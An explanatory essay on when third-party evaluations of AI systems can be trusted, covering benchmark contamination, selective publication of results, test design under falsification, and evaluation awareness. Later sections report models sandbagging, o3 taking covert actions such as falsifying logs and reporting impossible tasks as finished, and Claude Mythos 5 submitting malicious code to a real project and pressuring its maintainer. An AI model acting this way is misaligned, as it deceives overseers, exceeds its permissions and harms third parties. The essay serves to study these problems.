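# When third-party evaluations of AI systems can be trusted

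## What a third-party evaluation is and what makes it informative

A third-party evaluation of an AI system is an assessment of the system, or of the company that built it, by an organisation outside that company. The evaluators may attack the system to find out what it can do, check the company's reasoning about the system's dangers, or examine how the company guards its models and handles incidents. They report what they find to people who could not have found it out themselves. Most current interest is in "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

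The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) lists industry appeals, state laws, federal bills and executive action in the United States that aim to make outside assessment more formal. A month later, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noted in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. More evaluations will probably follow. Whether any one of them can be trusted depends on who did the work, who paid for it, what the evaluator could examine and what counted as a pass.

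### The four roles

The *developer* is the company whose AI system or safety practice is being evaluated. The *evaluator* is the outside organisation that tests the system or checks the developer's claims. The *payer* funds the evaluation and may be the developer, a donor, a government, a pooled fund or an insurer. The *receiver* is anyone who acts on the result, such as a hospital choosing a model, a regulator, an investor or a citizen.

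In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed several safety arguments from the developer Anthropic. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It runs on donations, so its donors paid for the reviews. Companies do give METR access to their models and tokens for using them, which have value even though they are not a fee.

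One organisation often holds two roles. A developer that hires its own evaluator is also the payer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, so the government both pays for its tests and receives the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors the companies select. This is slightly overstated, since METR has evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement. But twelve of the fifteen model evaluations that METR lists were partnerships with the developer.

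### Why receivers need outsiders

Customers cannot fully judge a model's safety by using it. They soon learn whether it writes good code, but not whether a thief could copy it from the company's servers, whether staff would notice a misbehaving AI agent, or how the model acts in a situation that nobody has tried. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that publishing more would only partly help, because many of the details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Anthropic similarly says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as figures on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows the material to evaluators, including a METR team with employee-like access, and has them publish evidence and conclusions.

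Developers gain from claiming their systems are safe, whether or not they are. Brundage and colleagues call the market consequence adverse selection, in which responsible developers pay for real precautions while less cautious ones make similar claims at lower cost. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart do not reward the careful firm. Safety claims can also mislead without anyone lying. A safety team may come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead, and members of a close team tend to keep their doubts to themselves. Outsiders have already caught problems that insiders missed or left alone. Brundage and colleagues cite government testers in Britain and the United States who found safety issues before release, which the developers then addressed.

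The developers' own account of what outsiders are for is more modest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set it out in a technical report of August 2025, *Third-Party Assessments*, which describes three functions:

- *Confirmation* checks the developer's own assessment. The outsider re-runs key tests, reviews whether the tests measure what they should, or follows the reasoning from the results to a conclusion about safety.
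- *Robustness* means examining the developer's safety claims by different methods, which the outsider usually chooses. It includes adversarial testing, in which experts try to break the safeguards.
- *Supplementation* lends the developer expertise or capacity that it lacks, for instance biosecurity specialists who help to design an internal test.

These differ a good deal in value to a receiver. Supplementation may well make a system safer, but it gives no independent verdict, because the specialist works on the developer's test and the developer announces the result. In the Forum's description, developers choose when to engage assessors and how deep the work goes, and assessors get only the minimum information necessary, whereas Brundage and colleagues want assessors to have deep access. Much of the disagreement about third-party evaluation stems from this difference.

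### Testing, verifying, auditing, certifying

In everyday use, the word "evaluation" covers several different activities. Brundage and colleagues use *assessment* as the umbrella term. Within it, *evaluation* measures or analyses properties of a system or organisation, and *verification* confirms whether a specific claim is true. An *audit* is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. *Certification* adds a formal declaration that the thing examined meets a standard.

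Capability testing is the easiest kind of evaluation to picture. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results from a simulated network that models try to break into, the hardest AISI had built. The two OpenAI models named in the title compromised the network in every completed run, without human help, and AISI had not planted a route in for them to find. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test and cautions that the results do not reflect how they behave with safeguards on, as in public deployment. The test therefore measured what the models can do and left open how safe the product is. Because a high score on such a test indicates a dangerous capability, a "pass" has to mean that the model stayed below some threshold.

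Verification starts from a claim the developer has made. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, in eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. About two weeks later, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered AI that speeds up AI research and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July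 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work that verifies developers' safety and security claims and evaluates their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks must rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information". An audit in this sense covers the whole organisation, including its information security, internal decision-making and own use of its models, because a model can do harm even if nobody outside the company uses it.

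Brundage and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether any such audit exists. They write that the practice as they define it had not begun by December 2025, yet they count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels. The levels rise as the auditor takes less on the company's word. The review examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer to auditing an organisation. It is a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR looked inside the companies but had no agreed standard to hold them to.

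Manufacturers of consumer goods pay Underwriters Laboratories to test and certify their products because buyers avoid goods that lack a trusted mark. For frontier AI, the current example of certification is a proposal for independent verification organizations (IVOs), described by the Center for Democracy and Technology. These outside assessors could certify models against specific claims or requirements, and their certificates might give only a pass or fail.

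### How much a pass is worth

A pass is informative in so far as safe systems pass more often than unsafe ones. The exact measure of this is the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = share of safe systems that pass ÷ share of unsafe systems that pass

Someone who receives an evaluation starts with some odds that the system is safe. If the system passes, they should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a safe system would pass divided by the probability that an unsafe one would. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change.

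Suppose the receiver of an evaluation thinks, before any test, that a system has a 70% chance of being safe. An honest test passes 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, so a safe system is 9.5 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. Out of 1,000 such systems, 665 of the 700 safe ones and 30 of the 300 unsafe ones pass. Since 665 of the 695 systems that pass are safe, a pass raises the chance that the system is safe from 70% to about 96%.

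Pressure on the evaluator, or gaming by the developer, could raise the share of unsafe systems that pass to 60%. *Gaming* means improving the measured result without improving the quality that the test is meant to measure. The same 665 safe systems would pass, but so would 180 unsafe ones, and a system that passed would have only about a 79% chance of being safe. Roughly one in five passing systems would be unsafe, up from one in twenty-three.

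| Test | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance of safety after a pass | Chance of safety after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 96% | 11% |
| Pressured or gamed | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 79% | 23% |
| Passes everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 70% | no system fails |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A pass becomes less informative almost entirely because more unsafe systems pass. If the honest test were harsher and passed only 80% of safe systems, a pass would still raise the chance of safety to about 95%, so strictness hurts developers more than receivers. A fail keeps most of its evidential value when a test becomes lenient, since a system that fails even then is probably unsafe.

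The conditions for a trustworthy evaluation can all be read as ways of keeping this ratio high. A developer who games the test by training a model on its questions helps unsafe systems pass without making them any safer. An evaluator who needs the developer's next contract has a reason to settle doubtful cases in the developer's favour, and each unsafe system that passes as a result increases the ratio's denominator. An evaluator who stands to lose heavily from a wrong verdict has a reason to resist that pressure.

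A developer that withholds failed evaluations makes a published pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a developer goes to three evaluators, one after another, and publishes only a pass. If the evaluators' errors are independent, an unsafe system has a 27% chance of passing at least once, compared with 10% on a single test. The chance that a system with a published pass is safe falls from 96% to about 90%, even though every evaluator acted honestly.

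Vague standards are a different problem, because without a definition of "safe" nobody can say which systems belong in the top of the fraction and which in the bottom. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low but had doubts about whether the models had crossed the early warning threshold. A bare "pass" would not have distinguished these two answers. A standard can also be clear but too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools, and judges that its scope was probably too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

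### Credible and correct

An evaluator can be honest, independent and free to publish, and still be wrong. Even the honest test above passes 30 unsafe systems in every 1,000. The larger worry is that the evaluator may have no test that separates safe systems from unsafe ones well. If an honest evaluator's best method passes 60% of unsafe systems, a system that passes has a 79% chance of being safe, the same as with a corrupt evaluator. The receiver may be worse off with the honest evaluator, because she may trust its reputation and assume the higher figure.

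Huo's (2026) NPR report, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, describes doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a test meant to detect skill at making biological weapons may only measure general knowledge of microbiology, and a hacking exercise may reward puzzle-solving more than the ability to attack a real network. The Forum also says there are still few people with both deep knowledge of such a field and the skill to draw out a model's full abilities.

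Re-running the developer's own test will expose a coding mistake or a misreported score, but an unsafe system that passed because of a flaw in the test's design will pass again, so the chance that the system is safe stays near 96%. If the outsider instead uses a different test that is equally good and has unrelated blind spots, only 1% of unsafe systems would pass both, and a double pass would put the chance of safety above 99%. This is the best argument for what the Forum calls robustness, although real tests rarely have wholly unrelated blind spots.

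Evaluators also cannot easily find out how good their tests are. To measure the share of unsafe systems that pass, they would need systems already known to be unsafe. They can build flawed models on purpose and count how many the test catches, but a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arose unnoticed in training.

Better access does not remove the difficulty of interpreting evidence either. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators saw a large amount of internal evidence, though Anthropic redacted most of the more informative parts from the published version. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about what it meant. METR had taken no fee and had seen the material itself, but there was no established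 way to interpret it.

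## Tests that a developer can prepare for or select from

Even a good test given by an honest evaluator can mislead if the developer knows the questions in advance, or can have its system take the test many times and show only the best result.

### What makes a result hard to game

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when a costly action can reveal a quality that others cannot see. His example was education. A degree can be evidence of ability even if the student learned nothing useful, provided that getting it costs less able people more. The same reasoning applies to a safety test. Let a pass be worth R to a developer, and let getting that pass cost C_safe if the system is safe and C_unsafe if it isn't. Only safe systems will pass if

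C_safe < R < C_unsafe

Suppose a pass is worth $10 million to a developer. If passing costs $1 million for a safe system and $40 million for an unsafe one, a pass is strong evidence of safety. If a copy of the questions lets the developer of an unsafe system pass for $2 million, both kinds of system pass and the receiver learns nothing. Charging every developer another $5 million for the test would not help, since both would still pay. A test is hard to game when passing costs much more for an unsafe system than for a safe one, but this also depends on how much a pass is worth. A test that nobody games while it is a research exercise may stop working once a licence or a large contract depends on it.

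A developer can raise a model's score by making the model safer or by gaming the test. If a test shows that a model gives dangerous chemistry advice, and the developer retrains it to stop giving such advice to anyone, the score rises because the model is safer. The developer is gaming the test if it trains the model to refuse only the questions on the test. Evaluators can distinguish the two by using new questions, because a real improvement carries over to them. Measurement error differs from gaming because it makes a score inaccurate even when nobody has tried to manipulate the result.

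Error and gaming can make each other worse, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One problem, for example, required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. Even an able model fails such a problem unless it saw the original solution in training. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of certain problems. The problems came from public code on which many developers train, so this exposure may well have been accidental, but the receiver still gets a score that is too high.

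### Training on the test or near it

People copy published test questions across the web, and developers train models on nearly all the text they can collect there. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) therefore argues that models will almost inevitably train on benchmarks, the standard problem sets used to compare them. A model that has learned the answers can repeat them even if it can't solve the problems.

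*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives direct evidence that some models have memorized benchmark questions and answers. The researchers took four public "base" models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out the next questions in the test set, with the answers, though none of this was in the prompt. One reproduced a typing error, "examble". Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced the complete question and reference answer for 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and for 85% of a set of science questions. The figures for DeepSeek's model were 9% and zero.

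The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four, while the DeepSeek model and one from Tencent lost less than two points each. The lower figure is not a fair estimate of ERNIE's ability, because the model might have solved some of the leaked questions by itself. On HumanEval, marking them all wrong cuts its score from 100% to under 4%. On the other hand, the method misses questions that a model has learned but does not recite. The experiment proves that the questions leaked, but not how much the leak raised the score.

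A developer can get much of the same benefit without the questions themselves. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes experiments in which training on altered copies of test items raised performance almost as much as training on clean data from the same field. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports results on 89 familiar coding tasks whose requirements or starting code other researchers had slightly changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. The changed tasks may have been somewhat harder, which would explain part of the drop.

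Kimi also showed more specific signs of exposure. When the researchers had it list its instructions for harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, it included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden grading program. In ordinary runs, it stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor.

All this evidence comes from tests on which developers want high scores. On a test of dangerous capability, leaked answers would make a model look more dangerous than it is. A developer who wanted to game such a test would instead train the model to refuse or fail the known questions. In both cases, the remedy is to use questions the developer has not seen.

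### Moving effort to what the test measures

A developer can also respond to a test by neglecting whatever it leaves out. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in their 1991 "multitask" model. A worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. More effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, for instance because the worker's time is limited. If the employer pays more for results on the measured task, the worker shifts effort to it from the other task. When both tasks matter, the employer may do better with weak incentives, or even a fixed wage, than with strong incentives for the measured task alone.

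A safety team might have 100 working days to split between preventing misuse by customers, which an evaluator tests, and preventing theft of the model, which nobody tests. If protection in each area equals the square root of the days spent on it, the first days add the most, and an even split gives √50 + √50 = 14.1 units. If the team responds to the test by spending 80 days on misuse, the total falls to √80 + √20 = 13.4, even though protection against misuse rises by about a quarter. If the company hires more people instead of taking days from theft prevention, protection against theft need not fall.

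The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American body, ran into this problem with a test that was doing a lot of good. In 2012 it began crashing cars at 40 miles an hour into a barrier that overlaps only a quarter of the front, on the driver's side. This misses most of the structure that normally absorbs the impact. At first, only about 10% of the vehicles earned a "good" rating. Over the next four years, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then rated good.

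For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers repeated the driver-side crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. Maximum intrusion into the RAV4's cabin was 13 inches greater than on the driver's side. Some vehicles that looked symmetrical under the bumper covers also did much worse on the passenger's side, so a visual inspection would not have caught the problem.

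The engineers also crashed two of the vehicles, including the RAV4, on the passenger's side in an older test with a 40% overlap, and found little difference from the driver's side. According to IIHS, this is because carmakers design many models for the global market, and countries with right-hand-drive cars run the older test on the other side. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test. Two vehicles are a small sample, but the multitask model predicts this pattern.

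The carmakers had made real improvements on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, after adjusting for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics. Every car has a driver but often no front passenger, and IIHS had itself encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker. A good rating was sound evidence of how well a car protected its driver, and it misled only buyers who took it to cover the front passenger as well.

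Extending the test to the passenger's side largely solved the problem. In the first official group of mid-size cars, 10 of 13 earned good ratings, according to *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test*, a Cars.com report. By 2023 nearly every vehicle that IIHS tested rated good on both sides. An AI evaluator can also add tests, but it has far more to cover because a general-purpose model can be used for so many different tasks.

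### Publishing the best of many trials

A developer can also raise its result by luck alone. Every test score contains some noise, so a developer can test ten equally good variants of a model and publish only the highest score. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a single score has a 6.7% chance of exceeding the true level by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. On average, the highest of the ten exceeds the true level by 1.54 standard deviations.

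Selection has a similar effect on a pass/fail test. The last column below assumes that every variant is unsafe and has an independent 10% chance of passing by mistake.

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations of noise | Chance that at least one unsafe variant passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 19% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 65% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 94% |
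| 50 | 2.25 | 99% |

Going to several evaluators and using the most favourable one, known as rating shopping, exploits the same arithmetic.

The best-documented case in AI is Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that developers could test several unreleased variants privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. In the first three months of 2025, the study counted 27 private variants from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for vision models.

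Singh and colleagues estimated the gain from this practice by simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They report about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. In a small live experiment, they entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

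LMArena's operators disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said their policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. They estimated that selection added only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this gain would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. They also argued that the simulation's result depended on a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily, and that the difference between the two identical copies' scores was within the margin of error.

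The two sides use the same calculation with different standard deviations. A gain of 11 points from 50 tests implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies 27, and a gain of 100 points from 10 implies 65. The identical copies had margins of roughly ±20 points. If these are 95% intervals, as is usual, the standard deviation of the noise was about 10, and the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 20 points. On the usual chess rating scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes. LMArena is therefore probably right that the simulation overstates the effect of noise. But the overlapping margins do not refute the criticism, because a developer benefits from noise when it picks the highest of several scores that differ only by chance.

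Variants usually differ in quality, so some of the gain is usually real. If the true differences and the noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of ten variants will score about 22 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will reflect better quality. LMArena is right to argue that helping developers find their best model is good, but the published score still needs correcting for the half that comes from noise.

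Private testing also gives developers data. A company that runs its own model for the site sees every question users send to that model, and 7.3% of the questions asked in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples drawn from Arena contests. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the site, the share of comparisons the model won against a fixed rival rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its score on a general knowledge benchmark fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set with an AI judge, so the result does not show a gain of that size on the live site. The experiment is still a clear example of how training on data similar to a test can raise the score on that test while improving little else.

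The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, a model tested anonymously before release has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. A developer that offers a model on the site before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. Developers may still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. New votes will remove the part of a score that came from luck, but not any advantage from tuning a model to the tastes of Arena's voters.

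### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence is to keep the questions secret. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation in several languages, has a private test set and publishes only sample questions. This makes its results harder for other researchers to reproduce and its errors harder to find. Engineers could audit SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, because they could read the problems. A developer that runs the model on its own servers also receives the questions as soon as the test starts, so they do not stay secret once they are used.

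In July, NIST, the US government's institute for measurement standards, launched a programme of blind tests called the AI Technology Evaluation (NIST, 2026). Organisations with unpublished data submit a dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST keeps the data isolated, scores every model the same way and publishes the results with their uncertainty. It treats the data and models as controlled information, which should reassure developers who worry about handing over a model.

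The programme is still small. It started with three tests and results from one model, and it is several phases away from its goal of hundreds of tests. Participation is voluntary. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tasks involve quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, so they measure how well a model analyses data, not how dangerous it is. NIST warns that results on so few datasets may not carry over to other data and do not amount to an endorsement of a product. The programme shows that a government body can run blind tests, but it has not yet produced evidence about safety.

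Evaluators can also write new questions for each round. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether three frontier models could guess hidden parts of test questions, since a correct guess suggests that the model has seen the question before. The models guessed correctly far less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. But new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so scores from different rounds are difficult to compare. New questions are also expensive if experts have to write them. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

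Choosing tests at random makes it risky for a developer to neglect any area, even if it knows every possible test. Suppose an evaluator randomly picks three of ten possible areas to test after the developer has finished its work. A developer that has neglected two of the ten has a 53% chance that at least one of them is tested. If IIHS had tossed a coin to choose which side of each car to test, carmakers would have had good reason to strengthen both. However, two developers may face tests of different difficulty, so random choice is better suited to checking a single company than to ranking several. The evaluator must also be ready to test all ten areas.

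The natural defence against selection is to register every run in advance and publish every result. Singh and colleagues recommend this for Arena, along with a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Someone who knows that a score is the best of 27 can discount it. However, some developers may then avoid testing early versions, since a poor result would be public and could reveal an unreleased product. Registration also covers only the runs that the evaluator knows about. A developer that can build a good imitation of the test can try out its variants internally and register only the best one.

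Finally, the evaluator can choose what to measure. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of checking the ones a company has selected, and to protect the criteria against gaming. This prevents a developer from picking the tests on which its system does well. But any mistake by the evaluator then directly affects the verdict, so the developer needs a chance to point out factual errors, though not to negotiate the result.

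### Designing a test that developers can partly fake

None of these defences is complete. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, asked what the best test looks like when the party being tested can secretly falsify what goes into it. Their main example is car emissions, where manufacturers have installed "defeat devices", software that reduces emissions only during a test. (An AI model that can tell when it is being tested might likewise behave better for the occasion.)

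In their model a system has a true quality s, and the receiver wants to approve it only if s is at least 0. The developer wants approval whatever the quality, and approval is worth 1 to it. It can make a system of quality s look better than it is, at a cost that grows with the size of the exaggeration. The best test sets its pass mark above the standard that the receiver actually cares about. A system that appears to reach the mark gets approval with probability p. One that appears to fall short still gets it with probability

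p − (cost of faking the pass mark)

or with probability zero if this is negative. The developer of a system below the mark then gains nothing by faking.

Suppose each point of exaggeration costs 0.1, the pass mark is 10 and p is 1. A system at −1 would need 11 points of exaggeration to pass, which would cost 1.1, more than approval is worth. A system at 4 needs only 6 points, which cost 0.6. Its developer does equally well by exaggerating or by reporting honestly and taking a 40% chance of approval, and the model assumes that the developer exaggerates. Every adequate system passes and every inadequate one fails, but the developers of adequate systems between 0 and 10 all exaggerate to reach the pass mark.

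Now suppose the scale ends at 6, so the pass mark can be no higher. Faking a score of 6 for a system just below 0 costs about 0.6. The test has to approve such a system about 40% of the time, or its developer would fake the result and pass every time. If faking costs even less, the best test also rejects some adequate systems.

Approving unsafe AI systems by lottery would be hard to defend, and evaluators rarely know how much money or effort it takes to game a test. Raising the pass mark is more practical because it leaves a margin for exaggeration. But it is unfair to a developer that refuses to exaggerate, because its system will often fail even though it is adequate.

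The results change if the receiver can detect falsification. The test can then lower a grade in proportion to the amount of faking, which requires more than two grades. In an earlier version of the paper, Perez and Skreta described an optimal test with a single failing grade and a continuous range of passing grades, which gives the receiver at least half the value of full information. Detection helps most when faking costs little, and if faking costs nothing, no test is informative without detection. Public AI benchmarks are close to this case because training on leaked answers costs a developer almost nothing. Checking these benchmarks for leaks and discounting the scores is likely to achieve more than raising the pass mark.

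## Systems that behave differently when tested

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with a "defeat device", software that turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software detected tests from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. According to the agency's violation notice, these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure" (quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*). Volkswagen admitted to installing the software in nearly half a million cars, according to Yacobucci's 2015 report to the US Congress, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's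 "Defeat Devices"*. The laboratory tests measured the exhaust accurately but did not predict what the cars would emit on the road.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code that detected emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to detect tests without anyone programming it to. Developers train models by rewarding good results, and if results in some situations depend on satisfying a grader, a model may learn to recognize those situations. The developer may not know this has happened, and an investigator will find no line of code that does it. Fines can deter a company from installing a defeat device, but they are less effective when the company cannot tell whether its product contains one.

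### Recognising a test and acting on it

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability may still behave the same in both, or it may behave better when it recognises a test of its conduct. It may also *sandbag*, deliberately scoring below its ability, which makes a dangerous model look harmless on a test of dangerous capability. Evaluation awareness, better behaviour during tests and sandbagging do not imply one another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it varied independently.

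There is strong evidence that models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 conversations and coding sessions came from tests (413 did) and which came from real use (333 did). A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

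These scores are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate, because a model that can answer the question may never raise it unprompted. Evaluators mostly measure unprompted awareness by reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes before it answers, which misses anything the model does not write down. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six models whose weights are public. In each, they found a pattern that separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the pattern barely predicted which responses would contain one. The pattern may reflect only the difference in style between test questions and casual chat, rather than a belief about being tested.

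A drop in how often a model states that it is being tested is hard to interpret. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such statements in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests or only mentioned fewer.

Evidence of sandbagging is thinner. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), written with Apollo, describes a test in which the company's o3 model learned that a high score would have an unwelcome consequence, such as blocking its deployment. o3 took misaligned actions in 1.7% of samples late in capabilities training, and the released model did so in 10.8%. During capabilities training, o3 also reasoned more and more about the evaluation when a high score would block deployment, but not when a low score would. Because the test showed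 o3 the incentive, these figures do not measure how often it would underperform on an ordinary capability test.

### Experiments that vary awareness

To find out whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness while keeping the test the same. Apollo and OpenAI did this in their 2025 study of anti-scheming training, which aims to stop models from covertly pursuing their own aims. The scenarios gave the model an incentive to act covertly, such as by falsifying a log to avoid a penalty or submitting an impossible coding task as finished. o3's reasoning sometimes included remarks that a scenario looked like a test of alignment. The researchers removed or inserted these remarks and measured what the model did next.

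Removing remarks about the scenario being a test raised o3's rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). So awareness of being tested made o3 behave better, but it still acted covertly in almost one run in five with the remarks inserted. Someone who saw the unedited results would have noticed the problem but underestimated it. The true effect could be larger, since deleting a remark does not guarantee that the model stops treating the scenario as a test.

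OpenAI then looked for where this awareness came from. In the alignment scenarios, the share of samples in which o3 remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during capability training, before any safety training. The capability training did not include such scenarios, so the rise is good evidence that the behaviour can arise without a dishonest developer. But o3 did not behave better as its awareness grew, and in many of the scenarios its rate of misaligned actions stayed high or increased.

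Later studies differ on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined how models' own values bias their answers. Opening each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. Without the note, most models showed little or no clear sign of awareness, so the original measurements were probably fair. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. It also cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who manipulated awareness directly and found that the effect varied between models in size and direction. Evaluators therefore have to measure the effect separately in each model.

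### The UK institute's replay of its July incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm.

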